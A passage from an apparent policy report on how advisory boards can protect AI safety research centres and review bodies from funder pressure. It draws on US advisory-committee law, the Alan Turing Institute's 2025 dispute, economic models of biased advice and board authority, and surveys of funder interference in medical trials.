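# Advisory boards as safeguards for the independence of research centres and AI safety review bodies

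## What advisory boards are and what they are meant to protect

An advisory board is a group of people, most of them from outside an organisation, who give that organisation advice it is free to reject. Universities, government agencies, charities and companies all use such boards, usually to get expertise they lack. This report is about boards with a different purpose, protecting researchers and reviewers from interference by whoever pays them. A university centre that studies the safety of AI systems may depend on grants from a company that sells such systems. A public institute that tests them may answer to a minister who wants the industry to grow. In both cases someone with power over the work has a stake in the result. A board of outsiders costs little to run, but it is uncertain how well it protects the work.

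In this report, the *funded unit* is the research centre, institute or review body that depends on someone else's money or authority, and the *funder* is the company, foundation or government that pays for it. Many funded units are part of a *host institution*, such as a university, an agency or a company. A *safety review body* assesses whether an AI system or a developer's practices are safe enough. A *governing board*, made up of directors or trustees, has the legal power to make decisions for an organisation, such as refusing a contract or dismissing a chief executive. An advisory board can only recommend such decisions.

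The US Congress wrote that difference into law for the federal government's own committees. The United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) covers nearly any board, panel or task force that the President or an agency uses to obtain advice, except groups made up wholly of federal officers and employees. Such a committee is "advisory only", and the official who receives the advice decides. A later section of the Code says agencies may use committees "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or the President provides otherwise. That exception matters because a body's title does not reliably show its powers. A group with "advisory" in its name may make the final decision on one matter, such as disputes over publication, and it then governs on that matter. A few AI developers have created boards with formal powers over safety, while some bodies with grander names have no such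 powers.

Such a board is meant to protect a unit's independence. The useful test of independence is whether the unit would have reached the same findings, and whether those findings would have reached the same readers, if the funder had hoped for the opposite result. An independent unit can still take some direction from its funder. A foundation can decide to pay for research on malaria and not on astronomy, for example, without compromising anyone's integrity.

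### Auditors, peer reviewers and trial monitors

People can easily credit an advisory board with the work of other outsiders who check research and organisations, such as auditors. An auditor reports whether an organisation meets a standard that someone else has written, such as accounting rules or a security checklist. An advisory board usually has no such standard, so its members have to judge whether the unit is asking sensible questions and treating the answers honestly.

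A peer-review panel judges one manuscript or grant application at a time, and its job ends once it has reached a decision. If a funder persuades a centre not to submit a paper for publication, no reviewer will hear of it, but a standing advisory board might.

Advisory boards most closely resemble the data monitoring committee of a clinical trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes this committee as a group of experts who review a trial's data as they accumulate and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor, often a drug company, sets up the committee, may pay its members and makes the final decision on whether to stop the trial. The committee's formal power is therefore only advisory.

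A drug trial's data monitoring committee differs from an ordinary advisory board in how much its members know. They are often the only people who see unblinded results, which show how patients on the drug fare against patients without it. The sponsor is deliberately not shown these results, because knowing them during the trial could bias how it runs the trial. Members discuss the comparison in a closed session with only the statistician who prepared it, and meet the sponsor's staff in open sessions on other business. An ordinary advisory board knows less than the organisation it advises, and much of what it does know comes from that organisation's managers.

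The FDA, which regulates drug trials, recommends that sponsors inform it of every safety-related recommendation a trial committee makes. A sponsor must report an increased rate of serious, unexpected harm if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that its drug was the cause. A sponsor that ignores its committee's safety advice therefore risks trouble with the regulator, a risk that a company ignoring its advisory board mostly does not face. However, FDA regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent.

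Under the same draft, members should have no part in designing or running the trial and no significant financial tie to the sponsor beyond their pay for serving. But the FDA acknowledges that a very strict reading of independence would exclude the researchers who know most, because they have usually worked with somebody in the field. Every outside board faces this difficulty. The FDA would let the sponsor's people and the investigators contribute what they know, within set limits on which data they may see, which sessions they may attend and in what role.

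### How funders apply pressure

A funder that dislikes where a piece of research is heading can respond in roughly five ways. The methods are simple, but surveys are needed to find out how often funders use them.

- It can choose the questions. If it pays for studies of a product's benefits and declines to pay for studies of its harms, the unwelcome result never comes into existence.
- It can withhold data. An AI developer may refuse access to a model or to its incident records, or grant access too late to be of use.
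- It can delay or alter publication. Contracts often give a funder time to look over a draft, and the look can take months, or end in a request for a gentler summary.
- It can press for a new director, or let the present one know that it might.
- It can threaten the budget. Nobody has to say anything out loud, because a director who knows the renewal date can work it out.

Governments, like companies, can do all of this. *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships*, a report on corporate money by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), concluded that the issues apply to government and nonprofit grants too. Ministries can put clearance clauses in grant contracts. They hold data that nobody else has, from health records to classified test results, and they often have a say in who leads a public institute. Unlike a company, a government can also change the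 law or the remit under which the unit exists.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, faced three of the five pressures in a single letter. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr. According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025), Kyle wanted defence and national security at the core of its work, suggested overhauling its leadership, and made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter. The BBC reported no demands about data or the publication of findings. The institute was badly placed to refuse because the government had supplied most of its £45m income in the year to March 2024, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. In August staff complained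 to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

It is harder to say how much the letter changed. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* linked it to a transformation in which the institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio. But the BBC noted that the institute's chief scientist had said in April, three months before Kyle wrote, that only 22 of its 104 projects would go forward. The chief executive, Jean Innes, stepped down later in 2025, after reports of staff unrest as well as Kyle's criticism, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. At the end of 2024, 93 employees had signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. When a funder applies pressure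 over problems that other people also complain about, the effect of that pressure is hard to isolate, and the funder can defend it more easily.

Kyle also had a case. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argued that the institute had spread itself too thin and neglected defence, and called for its entire board of trustees to be replaced. By the counterfactual test above, a turn towards defence research is not in itself a loss of independence, since a government may decide what research it wants to buy. The worry is that the institute may hold back the next finding that embarrasses a minister, because everyone there now knows what consequences a letter can have.

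Legal separation gave the Alan Turing Institute little protection. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees the institute's funding, declined to investigate an earlier staff complaint itself, saying that the institute is an independent legal entity, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*. The institute is legally independent, and its trustees form a full governing board. They could have refused the minister, but they would then have had to find most of their income elsewhere. Company money was no substitute for the public grant. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* describes a contribution that is tiny by comparison, and the government announced it.

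In spring 2026 UKRI published the results of a review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Its panel called for a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core and, in the same list, for "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny". "Reinstating" implies that such advice had lapsed. If so, the institute went through the largest change of direction in its history without a standing group of outside scientists who could have scrutinised the change in public. By November 2026 a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Taxpayers can fairly ask about value for money, but an institute could score well on it while its researchers avoided awkward subjects.

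### What a board can do, and what it needs

To counter a funder who steers the research questions, a board can approve the research agenda each year and publish it, including proposals the funder turned down. A board can do less about withheld data. Its members cannot produce records that a company keeps to itself, but they can document what the unit asked for and did not get. Boards are best suited to publication disputes, because these arise one at a time, each over a specific draft and publication date, and the funding contract can name the board as referee. The contract can also protect the director by giving the board seats on the hiring panel and requiring its consent for dismissal.

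The budget is the weak point, because no advisory board can oblige a funder to renew a grant. Its members can report publicly on what happened, or resign. Resignation draws attention, but each member can do it only once, and it removes from the board the people most willing to object, which may suit a funder who wants a quieter board.

Whether members can do any of these things depends on four features of the board, and the cases in this report differ mainly in those features.

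A board's independence depends first on who appoints its members. A funder that is the *appointing authority*, the person or body that chooses the members, can fill the board with people who will not challenge it. To guard against this, the United States Code requires any law that creates a federal advisory committee to contain provisions ensuring that the committee's advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". However, the same chapter also requires each agency head to designate an officer to control and supervise the committees' procedures and accomplishments, so the agency remains closely involved in their work.

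Under *at-will removal*, the appointing authority can dismiss a board member without giving a reason, while *for-cause removal* allows dismissal only on listed grounds, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. *Staggered terms* are fixed terms that end in different years, so that nobody can replace the whole board at once.

Members' access to information determines whether they hear of a problem at all. Some boards see only the papers that a director prepares for them, while others may talk to any employee and read any draft. The trial committee has the most access, since it sees data that even the sponsor does not.

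The last right is to publish or decide. A *publication right* lets a board, or a researcher, publish without the funder's consent. A power to decide makes the board a governing one on that matter. Some boards have no power to decide but are owed a response to their advice. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The President can still reject the advice.

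### An invented example: the delayed finding

In a hypothetical case, a university centre has 30 staff and an annual budget of £5m, of which an AI developer pays £4m. In March, the centre's researchers find that the developer's newest model gives dangerous instructions far more often than the company's own tests suggest. The developer plans to launch the model in June and asks the centre's director to delay publishing the findings until October, to allow for further checks. The developer's grant to the centre is up for renewal in September.

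Suppose first that the developer appoints the centre's five-member advisory board and can dismiss any member at will. The board meets twice a year and reads what the director sends. The easiest course for the director is to agree to the delay and tell nobody, so the board never learns of the request. If a braver director takes the request to the board, the members advise publication, but the developer rejects their advice. It can then dismiss whoever argued hardest, and the other four will see that they risk the same. They could resign, but they have signed confidentiality agreements, so the public would learn only of "differences over direction". The paper is delayed until October and may never be published.

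Meanwhile, the centre's website lists five respected names. These give people who read its earlier, more flattering papers some reason to trust those papers more, so a board like this can leave the public worse informed than having no board.

Under different rules, the university's senate would appoint the board's five members for five-year terms, with one term ending each year, and could remove them only for cause. Any researcher could call any member. If a dispute over a paper lasted longer than 30 days, the board could publish the paper itself.

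The lead researcher calls the chair within the week. One member has done paid work for the developer and withdraws from the discussion, which is known as *recusal*. The other four ask for the draft, the developer's email and its reasons. The developer may have a good reason, since the draft contains the exact wording that defeats the model's safeguards, and anyone could use it before the developer repairs the fault. The members agree to keep the wording out of print until the repair is done, but refuse to hold back the finding itself. The developer still objects, the 30 days run out, and the paper appears in May, a month before the launch.

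In September the developer does not renew its grant. If staff numbers fall in line with income, the centre will go from 30 people to six. The board had no power that could have prevented this. But the finding was published before the developer withdrew its money, and a company that does so four months after an unfavourable paper will have to explain the timing. The university may also be tempted to please the developer, since it benefits from the grant, and its senate picks the board's members. A director at another centre who saw this happen may propose projects less likely to upset funders the next year. No email would show that funding influenced the choice, so that centre's board could notice only if it also had a say in the research agenda.

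The second board would be weaker without any one of its protections. Without access to staff, its members would depend on the director for information, as the first board did, and might never learn of the request. Without the right to publish, they would learn of the request and could object, but their only remaining option would be to resign. If the developer could dismiss members at will, it could remove them all during the 30 days. Control over appointments would take longer to have an effect. If the developer filled each vacancy but had no other power over the board, this year's paper would still be published, because the developer would have chosen at most one of the five members. After three years it would have chosen three.

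## What formal models say about appointment, removal and information

The two boards of the invented centre differed in who chose the members, who could dismiss them, what they got to see and what they could publish. Economists have built formal models that bear on all four points, mostly with companies and government officials in mind. A model can prove only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but these models show how a board can fail even when every member is intelligent and means well. They also show cases where an obvious remedy backfires.

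### How much a biased adviser can convey

Most of this work starts from the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker does not, and the decision-maker must act. The two want somewhat different things. The adviser can say anything without direct penalty, nobody can check what the adviser says, and the decision-maker cannot promise in advance how to respond.

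In the standard case the fact is a number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose an AI developer would best serve its own aims by delaying a launch by a fraction θ of a year. The developer chooses a delay *a*, and its loss is (θ − a)². The adviser's loss is (θ + b − a)², so the adviser always wants a delay longer than the developer's ideal by *b*, the bias. A bias of 0.05 means about 18 extra days, and 0.3 means about three and a half months.

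If the adviser has even a small bias, the developer cannot rely on precise advice. If the developer believed exact figures, the adviser would add 18 days to each of them. The developer would learn to subtract 18 days, and the adviser would then add more. The adviser can be believed only when making vague statements, such as "a short delay" or "a long one", where each covers a range wide enough that the adviser gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Wolitzky (2024) derives the condition for this case in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for a course at MIT. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1.

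With b = 0.05, the adviser can use at most three messages, since three give 0.6 and four give 1.2, which is over the limit. The three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the developer responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of its range. The adviser, who wants more delay, is least informative when recommending a long one, because "long" covers more than half the scale. With b = 0.3, even two messages give 1.2, so the adviser sends the same message whatever the facts and the developer learns nothing from it.

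| Bias b | Most messages possible | Share of the uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The last column measures uncertainty by variance, the average squared error of the developer's choice. These figures are also the best case. There is always another outcome in which the developer ignores the adviser, who then has no reason to choose words with care, which gives the developer no reason to start listening. A board can get stuck there even if its bias is small. (The original proof contained mistakes. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

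Bias in this sense measures the distance between a board member's aims and those of an audience, so the same member can have a different bias towards each audience. It does not imply dishonesty and is not necessarily a fault. A member who weighs the risks of a model exactly as the public does has no bias towards the public but may have a bias of 0.3 towards the developer. The developer would then believe nothing that the member told it in private, though it could learn a good deal from a member who thinks more like the company.

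A funder has a legitimate reason to appoint people who share its outlook, because they will give it more precise advice. But the public then reads reports from people whose aims are further from its own. Who should appoint the members therefore depends on who the advice is for, and a board that exists to reassure outsiders should not have members chosen because they share the funder's outlook. A report that both audiences read is harder to analyse, because the member must use the same words for two readers with different aims.

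Several advisers can do better than one. Wolitzky describes a decision-maker who asks two advisers separately and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both dislike. Neither then gains by lying when the other is honest. Wolitzky concedes that the set-up may not be realistic, and two colleagues who talk beforehand can defeat it. But it suggests that a board should collect its members' opinions in writing before they meet, whereas most boards issue one agreed statement.

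### What managers tell a board

Crawford and Sobel assume that the adviser already knows the facts, but advisory boards mostly learn them from the managers they are meant to check, and those managers can anticipate the consequences of sharing them. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) model company boards that both advise and monitor a chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. An independent board monitors him more closely, so he may tell it less, and shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

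An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that a manager gains 10 from good advice on a troubled project and loses 30 if the board stops it. A friendly board that knew about the trouble would stop the project one time in five, for an average loss to the manager of 6. He tells this board, since the advice is worth more to him than that. An independent board would stop the project half the time, for an average loss of 15, so he keeps quiet. The friendly board therefore stops a fifth of the troubled projects, while the independent board stops none because it never hears of them.

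Adams and Ferreira also compared single boards with dual systems, which divide the work between two boards. If one board only advises and the other only monitors, the manager can be frank with the advisers without giving the monitors information to use against him, and strict monitoring doesn't reduce the advice he gets. This holds only if the advisers don't pass on what he tells them. If the two boards share minutes or members, the manager faces the same trade-off as with a single board. The monitors also need another source of facts, because they don't hear the manager's frank conversations with the advisers.

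In the numerical example, if a rule forces the manager to report every troubled project, the independent board stops half of them and the friendly board still stops a fifth, so the ranking reverses. Whether a rule has this effect depends on how much choice it leaves the manager. A duty to answer the board's questions leaves him a lot, because members have to know what to ask. A duty to send "all material information" lets him decide what is material. An automatic feed removes that choice by sending test results and incident reports to the board at the same time as managers receive them.

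The rule works even better if the board knows which tests exist. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which people can say anything from models in which they can withhold evidence but not falsify it. In the second kind, managers with good results will show them, so a board that knows a test took place can treat a missing result as a bad one. A public register in which staff list tests before running them would give the board that knowledge.

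Disclosure rules don't cover a manager's hunches or the tests he decides not to run. An AI developer that must hand over every evaluation may order fewer of them, or ask for the awkward ones by telephone. A disclosure rule therefore needs to be paired with a rule about which tests are compulsory.

Comparing companies that have friendly boards with companies that have independent ones cannot settle how large these effects are. In their survey of research on company boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that a board's make-up and behaviour are linked, because whatever leads a company to choose certain directors may also explain what happens under them. Estimates of how much the appointment of directors matters have to account for this.

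### Formal and real authority

Giving a board the power to decide is often not enough to overcome a manager's reticence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone who holds the right but knows little about the choices will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse.

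In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among at least three projects that look identical at the outset. By making an effort, the superior learns what each project would yield with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. Some projects would do serious damage, so someone who has learned nothing would rather choose no project than guess. The superior picks her favourite project if she is informed, and otherwise accepts an informed subordinate's proposal as long as their interests overlap enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

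If the superior is a board with legal power over launches and the subordinate is the management team that proposes launch plans, a well-informed board will overrule the managers more often, so they have less reason to investigate. Under one simple cost function, the managers learn the facts with probability 1 − E, where E is the board's own probability of learning them. A board that meets twice a year and has E = 0.1 makes its own informed choice in 10% of cases and approves the managers' plan in 81%, and in the other 9% nobody knows enough to propose anything. If the board works much harder and raises E to 0.6, it makes its own choice in 60% of cases and approves the managers' plan in 16%, but the cases in which nobody knows enough rise to 24%. Aghion and Tirole call the managers' reduced effort a loss of "initiative", and it is a drawback of close supervision. A safety review body may find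 this loss acceptable if the managers' initiative went mostly into finding reasons to launch.

Lack of time has the same effect as lack of effort. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they did nothing before the documents arrived. They also show that the shorter a project's useful life, the less the superior investigates before approving it. They suggest, without a formal proof, that a subordinate might therefore submit a self-serving proposal late, and that a wary superior could then treat lateness as a warning. A board that receives a safety report two days before a launch has good grounds to treat the timing as a warning.

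In the model, a subordinate may also withhold information, which fits with Adams and Ferreira's result. He benefits from a better-informed superior only if her favourite project suits him well enough. Suppose her favourite would give him 40% of what he would get from his own, and he has a 70% chance of learning enough to make his own proposal. He then keeps his early knowledge to himself, because he does better when she is busy and uninformed. If she could not overrule him, he would gain by telling her everything. So when aims conflict sharply, a board without powers may hear more than a board with them. Aghion and Tirole find that the reverse can hold when aims are close and passing on information takes some trouble.

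An advisory board without formal authority can still have real authority if it knows things that the funder does not. The data monitoring committee of a drug trial has real authority in this sense, because the sponsor makes the final decision but has little basis for disagreeing with the committee. An AI developer usually knows far more about its own model than any outside board does, so its advisory board starts with neither formal nor real authority.

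### Advisers who protect their reputation

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes an adviser who has a reason to lie despite wanting exactly what the decision-maker wants, whereas the problems described so far came from conflicting aims.

The world is in one of two equally likely states, 0 or 1, and the adviser receives a signal that is right more often than not. A "good" adviser shares the decision-maker's aims, while a "bad" one always pushes for a higher action. The decision-maker cannot tell which kind he has. After acting, he learns the true state and revises his opinion of the adviser, and the two then play a second round.

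In an AI example, the decision-maker is a minister choosing how tightly to restrict an AI model, and state 1 means that the model is dangerous. The bad adviser wants restrictions whatever the evidence. If signals are right 80% of the time and the minister is 90% sure that his adviser is good, a warning in the final round raises his estimate that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 75%. If he is only 50% sure of the adviser, the same warning raises it to 60%. An honest adviser who wants future warnings to count therefore gains a good deal from being trusted.

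She can lose that trust by telling the truth in the earlier round. Zealots issue warnings more often, so any warning makes her look more like a zealot. Morris shows that this happens even when the danger turns out to be real, though a correct warning may lose her less trust than a mistaken one. She is therefore tempted to reassure the minister now so that he will listen later. If the later decisions matter enough to her, she conveys no information in the first round.

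Conversely, if people suspect that board members are too close to industry, an honest member who finds that an AI model is safe has a reason to sound worried. In both cases, the member shades her advice away from the bias that others suspect. Appointment by a body that both sides trust would reduce the suspicion and the temptation to shade advice, so it can make members more candid as well as less biased.

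In Morris's model, concern for reputation also restrains bad advisers, and early advice helps the decision-maker find out whether his adviser is good or bad. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

In the last round, advisers no longer need to protect their standing with the minister, so a good adviser tells the truth and a bad one drops all restraint. How members behave near the end of their terms, and whether those terms really end, therefore matter to the design of a board.

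### How long it takes to replace a board

Suppose a board has nine members on staggered three-year terms, with three seats falling vacant each year, and the appointing authority turns against it. A majority is five, so the authority needs two rounds of appointments, which give it six members. This takes a year if the first round is about to begin and nearly two years if a round has just ended. If the authority can remove members at will, it can dismiss all nine and name their successors in a day. Governments have in fact dismissed whole committees at once.

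A delay of that length will not protect a ten-year research programme, and it shrinks if the authority already has supporters on the board. If there are two, and their terms have longer to run, the authority needs only three new appointments to reach five votes. Longer terms help more than most other changes. If members serve for six years and three seats fall vacant every second year, the authority needs two rounds of appointments to gain a majority, which takes between two and four years. With nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, it needs five rounds.

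An authority can also damage the board by appointing nobody. If five members must be present for a vote, the board can still act when one round of unfilled vacancies leaves six members, but not when a second leaves three. A rule that members stay until their successors arrive prevents this, but it lets the authority replace a member whose term has ended whenever it chooses.

Renewable terms weaken the protection even if no one is dismissed. Suppose a member wants a second term and believes that voting against the funder would cut the chance of renewal from 80% to 30%. By voting that way, the member would give up, on average, half of what a second term is worth to them. On the nine-person board, three members face such a decision within a year and six within two years, so the authority may get six cautious members before it has replaced anyone. Renewals also help the authority choose members,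 because it can look at three years of votes and keep the members it liked instead of guessing how newcomers will behave.

A single term removes this incentive, but the board loses experience because members leave at about the time they have learned where to look. One six-year term is a reasonable compromise, as is letting a different body decide on renewals. Under either arrangement, members may still hope for a consultancy or a seat on another board that the same authority controls.

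For-cause removal protects the timetable only up to a certain level of pressure. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who has delegated a decision and can take it back only at some loss to herself, as when a legislature impeaches a president. She tolerates decisions that harm her less than taking back control would, and reverses those that harm her more. Similarly, if removing a board would do a funder 5 units of harm in legal fees and embarrassment, the funder will tolerate a paper that does it 2 units of harm, but not one that does it 10. For-cause protection therefore works in ordinary disputes and is weakest when a finding harms the funder most, so a board's rules should make removal damaging enough to deter the funder even in the largest dispute the board is likely to face.

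### Where the models fit unpaid academics badly

Many advisory boards consist of professors who receive little more than travel expenses. They differ from the people in these models, and some of the differences do not favour independence.

Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the adviser has the facts from the start, but a professor on an advisory board has to spend evenings finding them. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed the model so that the adviser must put in effort to learn, and found that she then passes on everything she learns, because she has no reason to work to discover a distinction she would not report. Information is lost because there are questions she never looks into. For an unpaid panel, this is a more plausible failure than withholding what it knows. A rule that protects candour will not fix it, but paying members for their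 time or giving them a small staff to read the documents might.

The assumption that lying has no consequences for the speaker also fits academics poorly. A professor who misstates a result in writing risks her standing with people who can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the intermediate case, where false statements are possible but have consequences for the speaker. The counts of three messages and none are therefore probably too pessimistic for her. Even if she is unpaid, she still has some bias, since she may want access to the developer's models for her own research, or jobs there for her students.

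In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive values the board's advice enough to be candid in order to get it. A large AI developer employs hundreds of specialists and may learn little from a panel of nine outsiders. If so, it will tell even a friendly panel little.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior works harder the more she stands to gain. An unpaid board member gains a line on her CV whether or not she reads the papers. Aghion and Tirole also discuss shared ownership, where each partner can leave the checking to the others. If nine members each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a fault, the board has a 61% chance of spotting it. If each relaxes because eight others are reading, and the individual chance falls to 2%, the board's chance falls to 17%. One member with a 30% chance would do better. Assigning each document to a named member is a simple defence.

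Morris's adviser cares about her influence with one decision-maker. Academics care at least as much about the opinion of other academics, who may admire a colleague for quarrelling publicly with a company. That weakens the pressure to please the appointing authority but adds pressure to look well informed. In *Professional Advice* (2005), looking well informed is the expert's main aim, and others judge her by comparing her advice with what later happens. However detailed her knowledge, she effectively sends at most two messages. When such experts speak one after another, they end up following earlier speakers, and the group never fully learns the truth. This model is perhaps the closest to a board of professors, and it gives a chair some reason to ask the most eminent member to speak last.

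## Surveys, experiments and statistics on funders and advisers

Researchers have tried to measure how often funders interfere with research and how much a financial tie affects an adviser's vote, neither of which can be learned from the models. They have done so mostly in medicine, where ethics committees, journals and drug regulators keep records that outsiders can study.

### How often funders interfere

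The simplest method is to ask researchers. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) asked one author from each of 208 trials of programmes on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking and drug use whether the funder had done any of seven things on that trial. These included reluctance to publish unfavourable results, delay until a better time, such as after an election, and attempts to discredit the research team. The trials came from reviews by Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. Half of the authors replied. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one of the seven. Nine reported reluctance to publish, the most common complaint, and six said the funder had asked them to change their conclusions.

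The 18% figure could be too high or too low. The share of all 208 trials would be 9% if none of the authors who did not respond had met any pressure, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is too low, because they found authors through published papers and so missed any trial whose funder had prevented publication. But they also counted funders who had pressed only "a little", and they did not establish whether reluctance meant trying to block a paper or just complaining about it. Since every trial in the sample was published, the figure mostly measures how often funders tried to interfere rather than how often they succeeded.

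Pressure was most common, at 28%, with funding from government bodies whose main job is not research, such as health departments and local councils, compared with 19% for dedicated research agencies. Nobody whose trial was funded only by companies or only by charities reported any pressure. This is weak evidence that companies behave well, because the percentages imply that company, charity and mixed funding together supported only about 30 of the trials. The difference between the two kinds of government funder may also be due to chance. After adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds of pressure were 2.2 times as high with a non-research body, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.4 to 12. Still, one would expect this pattern if funders apply pressure when they have something to defend. A health department that funds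 a trial of its own programme is in much the same position as a company that funds a test of its product.

Scientists employed by the government are even closer to their funder. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union, surveyed federal scientists for *The Big Chill* (2013). According to McCrabb and colleagues' summary, 24% said they had been asked in the previous five years to exclude findings from a report, and 37% said they had been stopped from answering journalists' questions in their own field. Scientists with a grievance were probably the most likely to answer their union's survey, so both figures may be too high. Among Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, 34% of government employees and 30% of industry employees reported suppression, mostly of internal communication and contact with the media, compared with 5% of university staff. Universities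 may protect their researchers, or their researchers may produce fewer results that embarrass an employer.

These surveys measure different things, so they do not show that the true rate is about one in five everywhere. McCrabb and colleagues asked about a single trial, while the Canadian union asked about five years of work. At 18% per trial, someone who ran five unrelated trials would have a 63% chance of facing pressure at least once, far above the 24% in the Canadian survey. The questions and the people surveyed differ too much to say which figure is nearer the truth, but the surveys do show that interference is neither rare nor typical for funded researchers.

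Delay alone can serve a funder's purposes. Stephen Sedley, a former British judge who led an inquiry into unpublished government research, described how Parliament made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without seeing key findings that the Department of Health had deliberately held back. A board that can publish after 30 days would have helped, but one that meets twice a year would probably have acted too late.

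### What research contracts allow

Contracts can provide written evidence of pressure that people forget or prefer not to mention. In 2004 Michelle Mello and two colleagues asked research administrators at 122 US medical schools which terms they would accept from a company that paid for a clinical trial. Health Care Renewal's *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005) reported that 107 responded, a rate of 91% after excluding schools that did no clinical research. About 85% said they would refuse a clause that let the company revise manuscripts or decide whether results appeared. But California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* reported that half would let the company write up the results for a journal. At least a third of the schools must therefore have been willing to let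 the company draft the paper while refusing it a veto over the paper.

Mello and her colleagues could not examine the contracts, and administrators may accept looser terms than they say they would when a large trial is at stake. For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues read the protocols, or detailed plans, of trials approved between 2000 and 2003. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada gave them access, and they did not ask the companies for permission. Companies were involved in 647 of the trials. The protocols of 456 of these mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 (86%) the company could block a paper or at least review it first. Only 39 placed no such constraint on the researchers.

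The 86% includes both rights to stop publication and rights to comment on a draft, which are much weaker. Kasenda and colleagues had meant to count the two separately, but merged them because the protocols were worded so vaguely. They describe an earlier, smaller Danish study by Gøtzsche and colleagues, which found that the company could have prevented publication in half of the trials. The vague wording is also a problem for researchers, who may learn what a clause means only when the company invokes it.

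Kasenda and colleagues could read the publication agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles did not mention the agreement. Another 25 implied that the authors had been free to publish, but in 18 of those cases the protocol gave the company a right to review or block the paper. Two thirds of all the articles had at least one author who was a company employee and could influence the text without invoking any clause.

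Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the researchers whether the companies used their rights, but their counts allow a crude check. Journals published 61% of the trials with a restriction and 72% of those without. But only 39 trials had no restriction, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and academics rather than companies had sponsored most of those 39. The trials are also more than twenty years old, and journals have since asked authors to disclose more.

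The right to publish is also of little use to researchers who cannot see the data. In 2002 a team at Duke University surveyed medical schools about their agreements with companies. At the median school, according to Duke Health, only 1% of agreements guaranteed authors independent access to all the data from a multi-site trial. The figure was 50% for schools that coordinated such trials. Most researchers were guaranteed access only to the results from their own site, which they could publish freely without learning that other sites had found something worse.

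These studies apply fairly directly to advisory boards, because the same contracts would set out a board's powers over publication. A clause that lets the funder "comment" should state how long the funder has and what happens when that time runs out. Kasenda and colleagues accept that a pending patent, or the wish to publish a trial's main results before any partial ones, can justify delaying publication for a fixed period. They also want ethics committees to consider the company's rights before approving a trial, and they suggest recording the agreements in public trial registers. A university centre could make its own agreements public now by posting its funding contracts on its website.

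### Whether funding changes results

Other researchers compare the findings of industry-sponsored studies with those of other studies. Cochrane has combined such comparisons in successive editions of one review. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an edition based on 48 papers, in which industry-sponsored studies more often reported that a drug or device worked and more often concluded that the treatment was beneficial. The 2017 edition covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and found much the same, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

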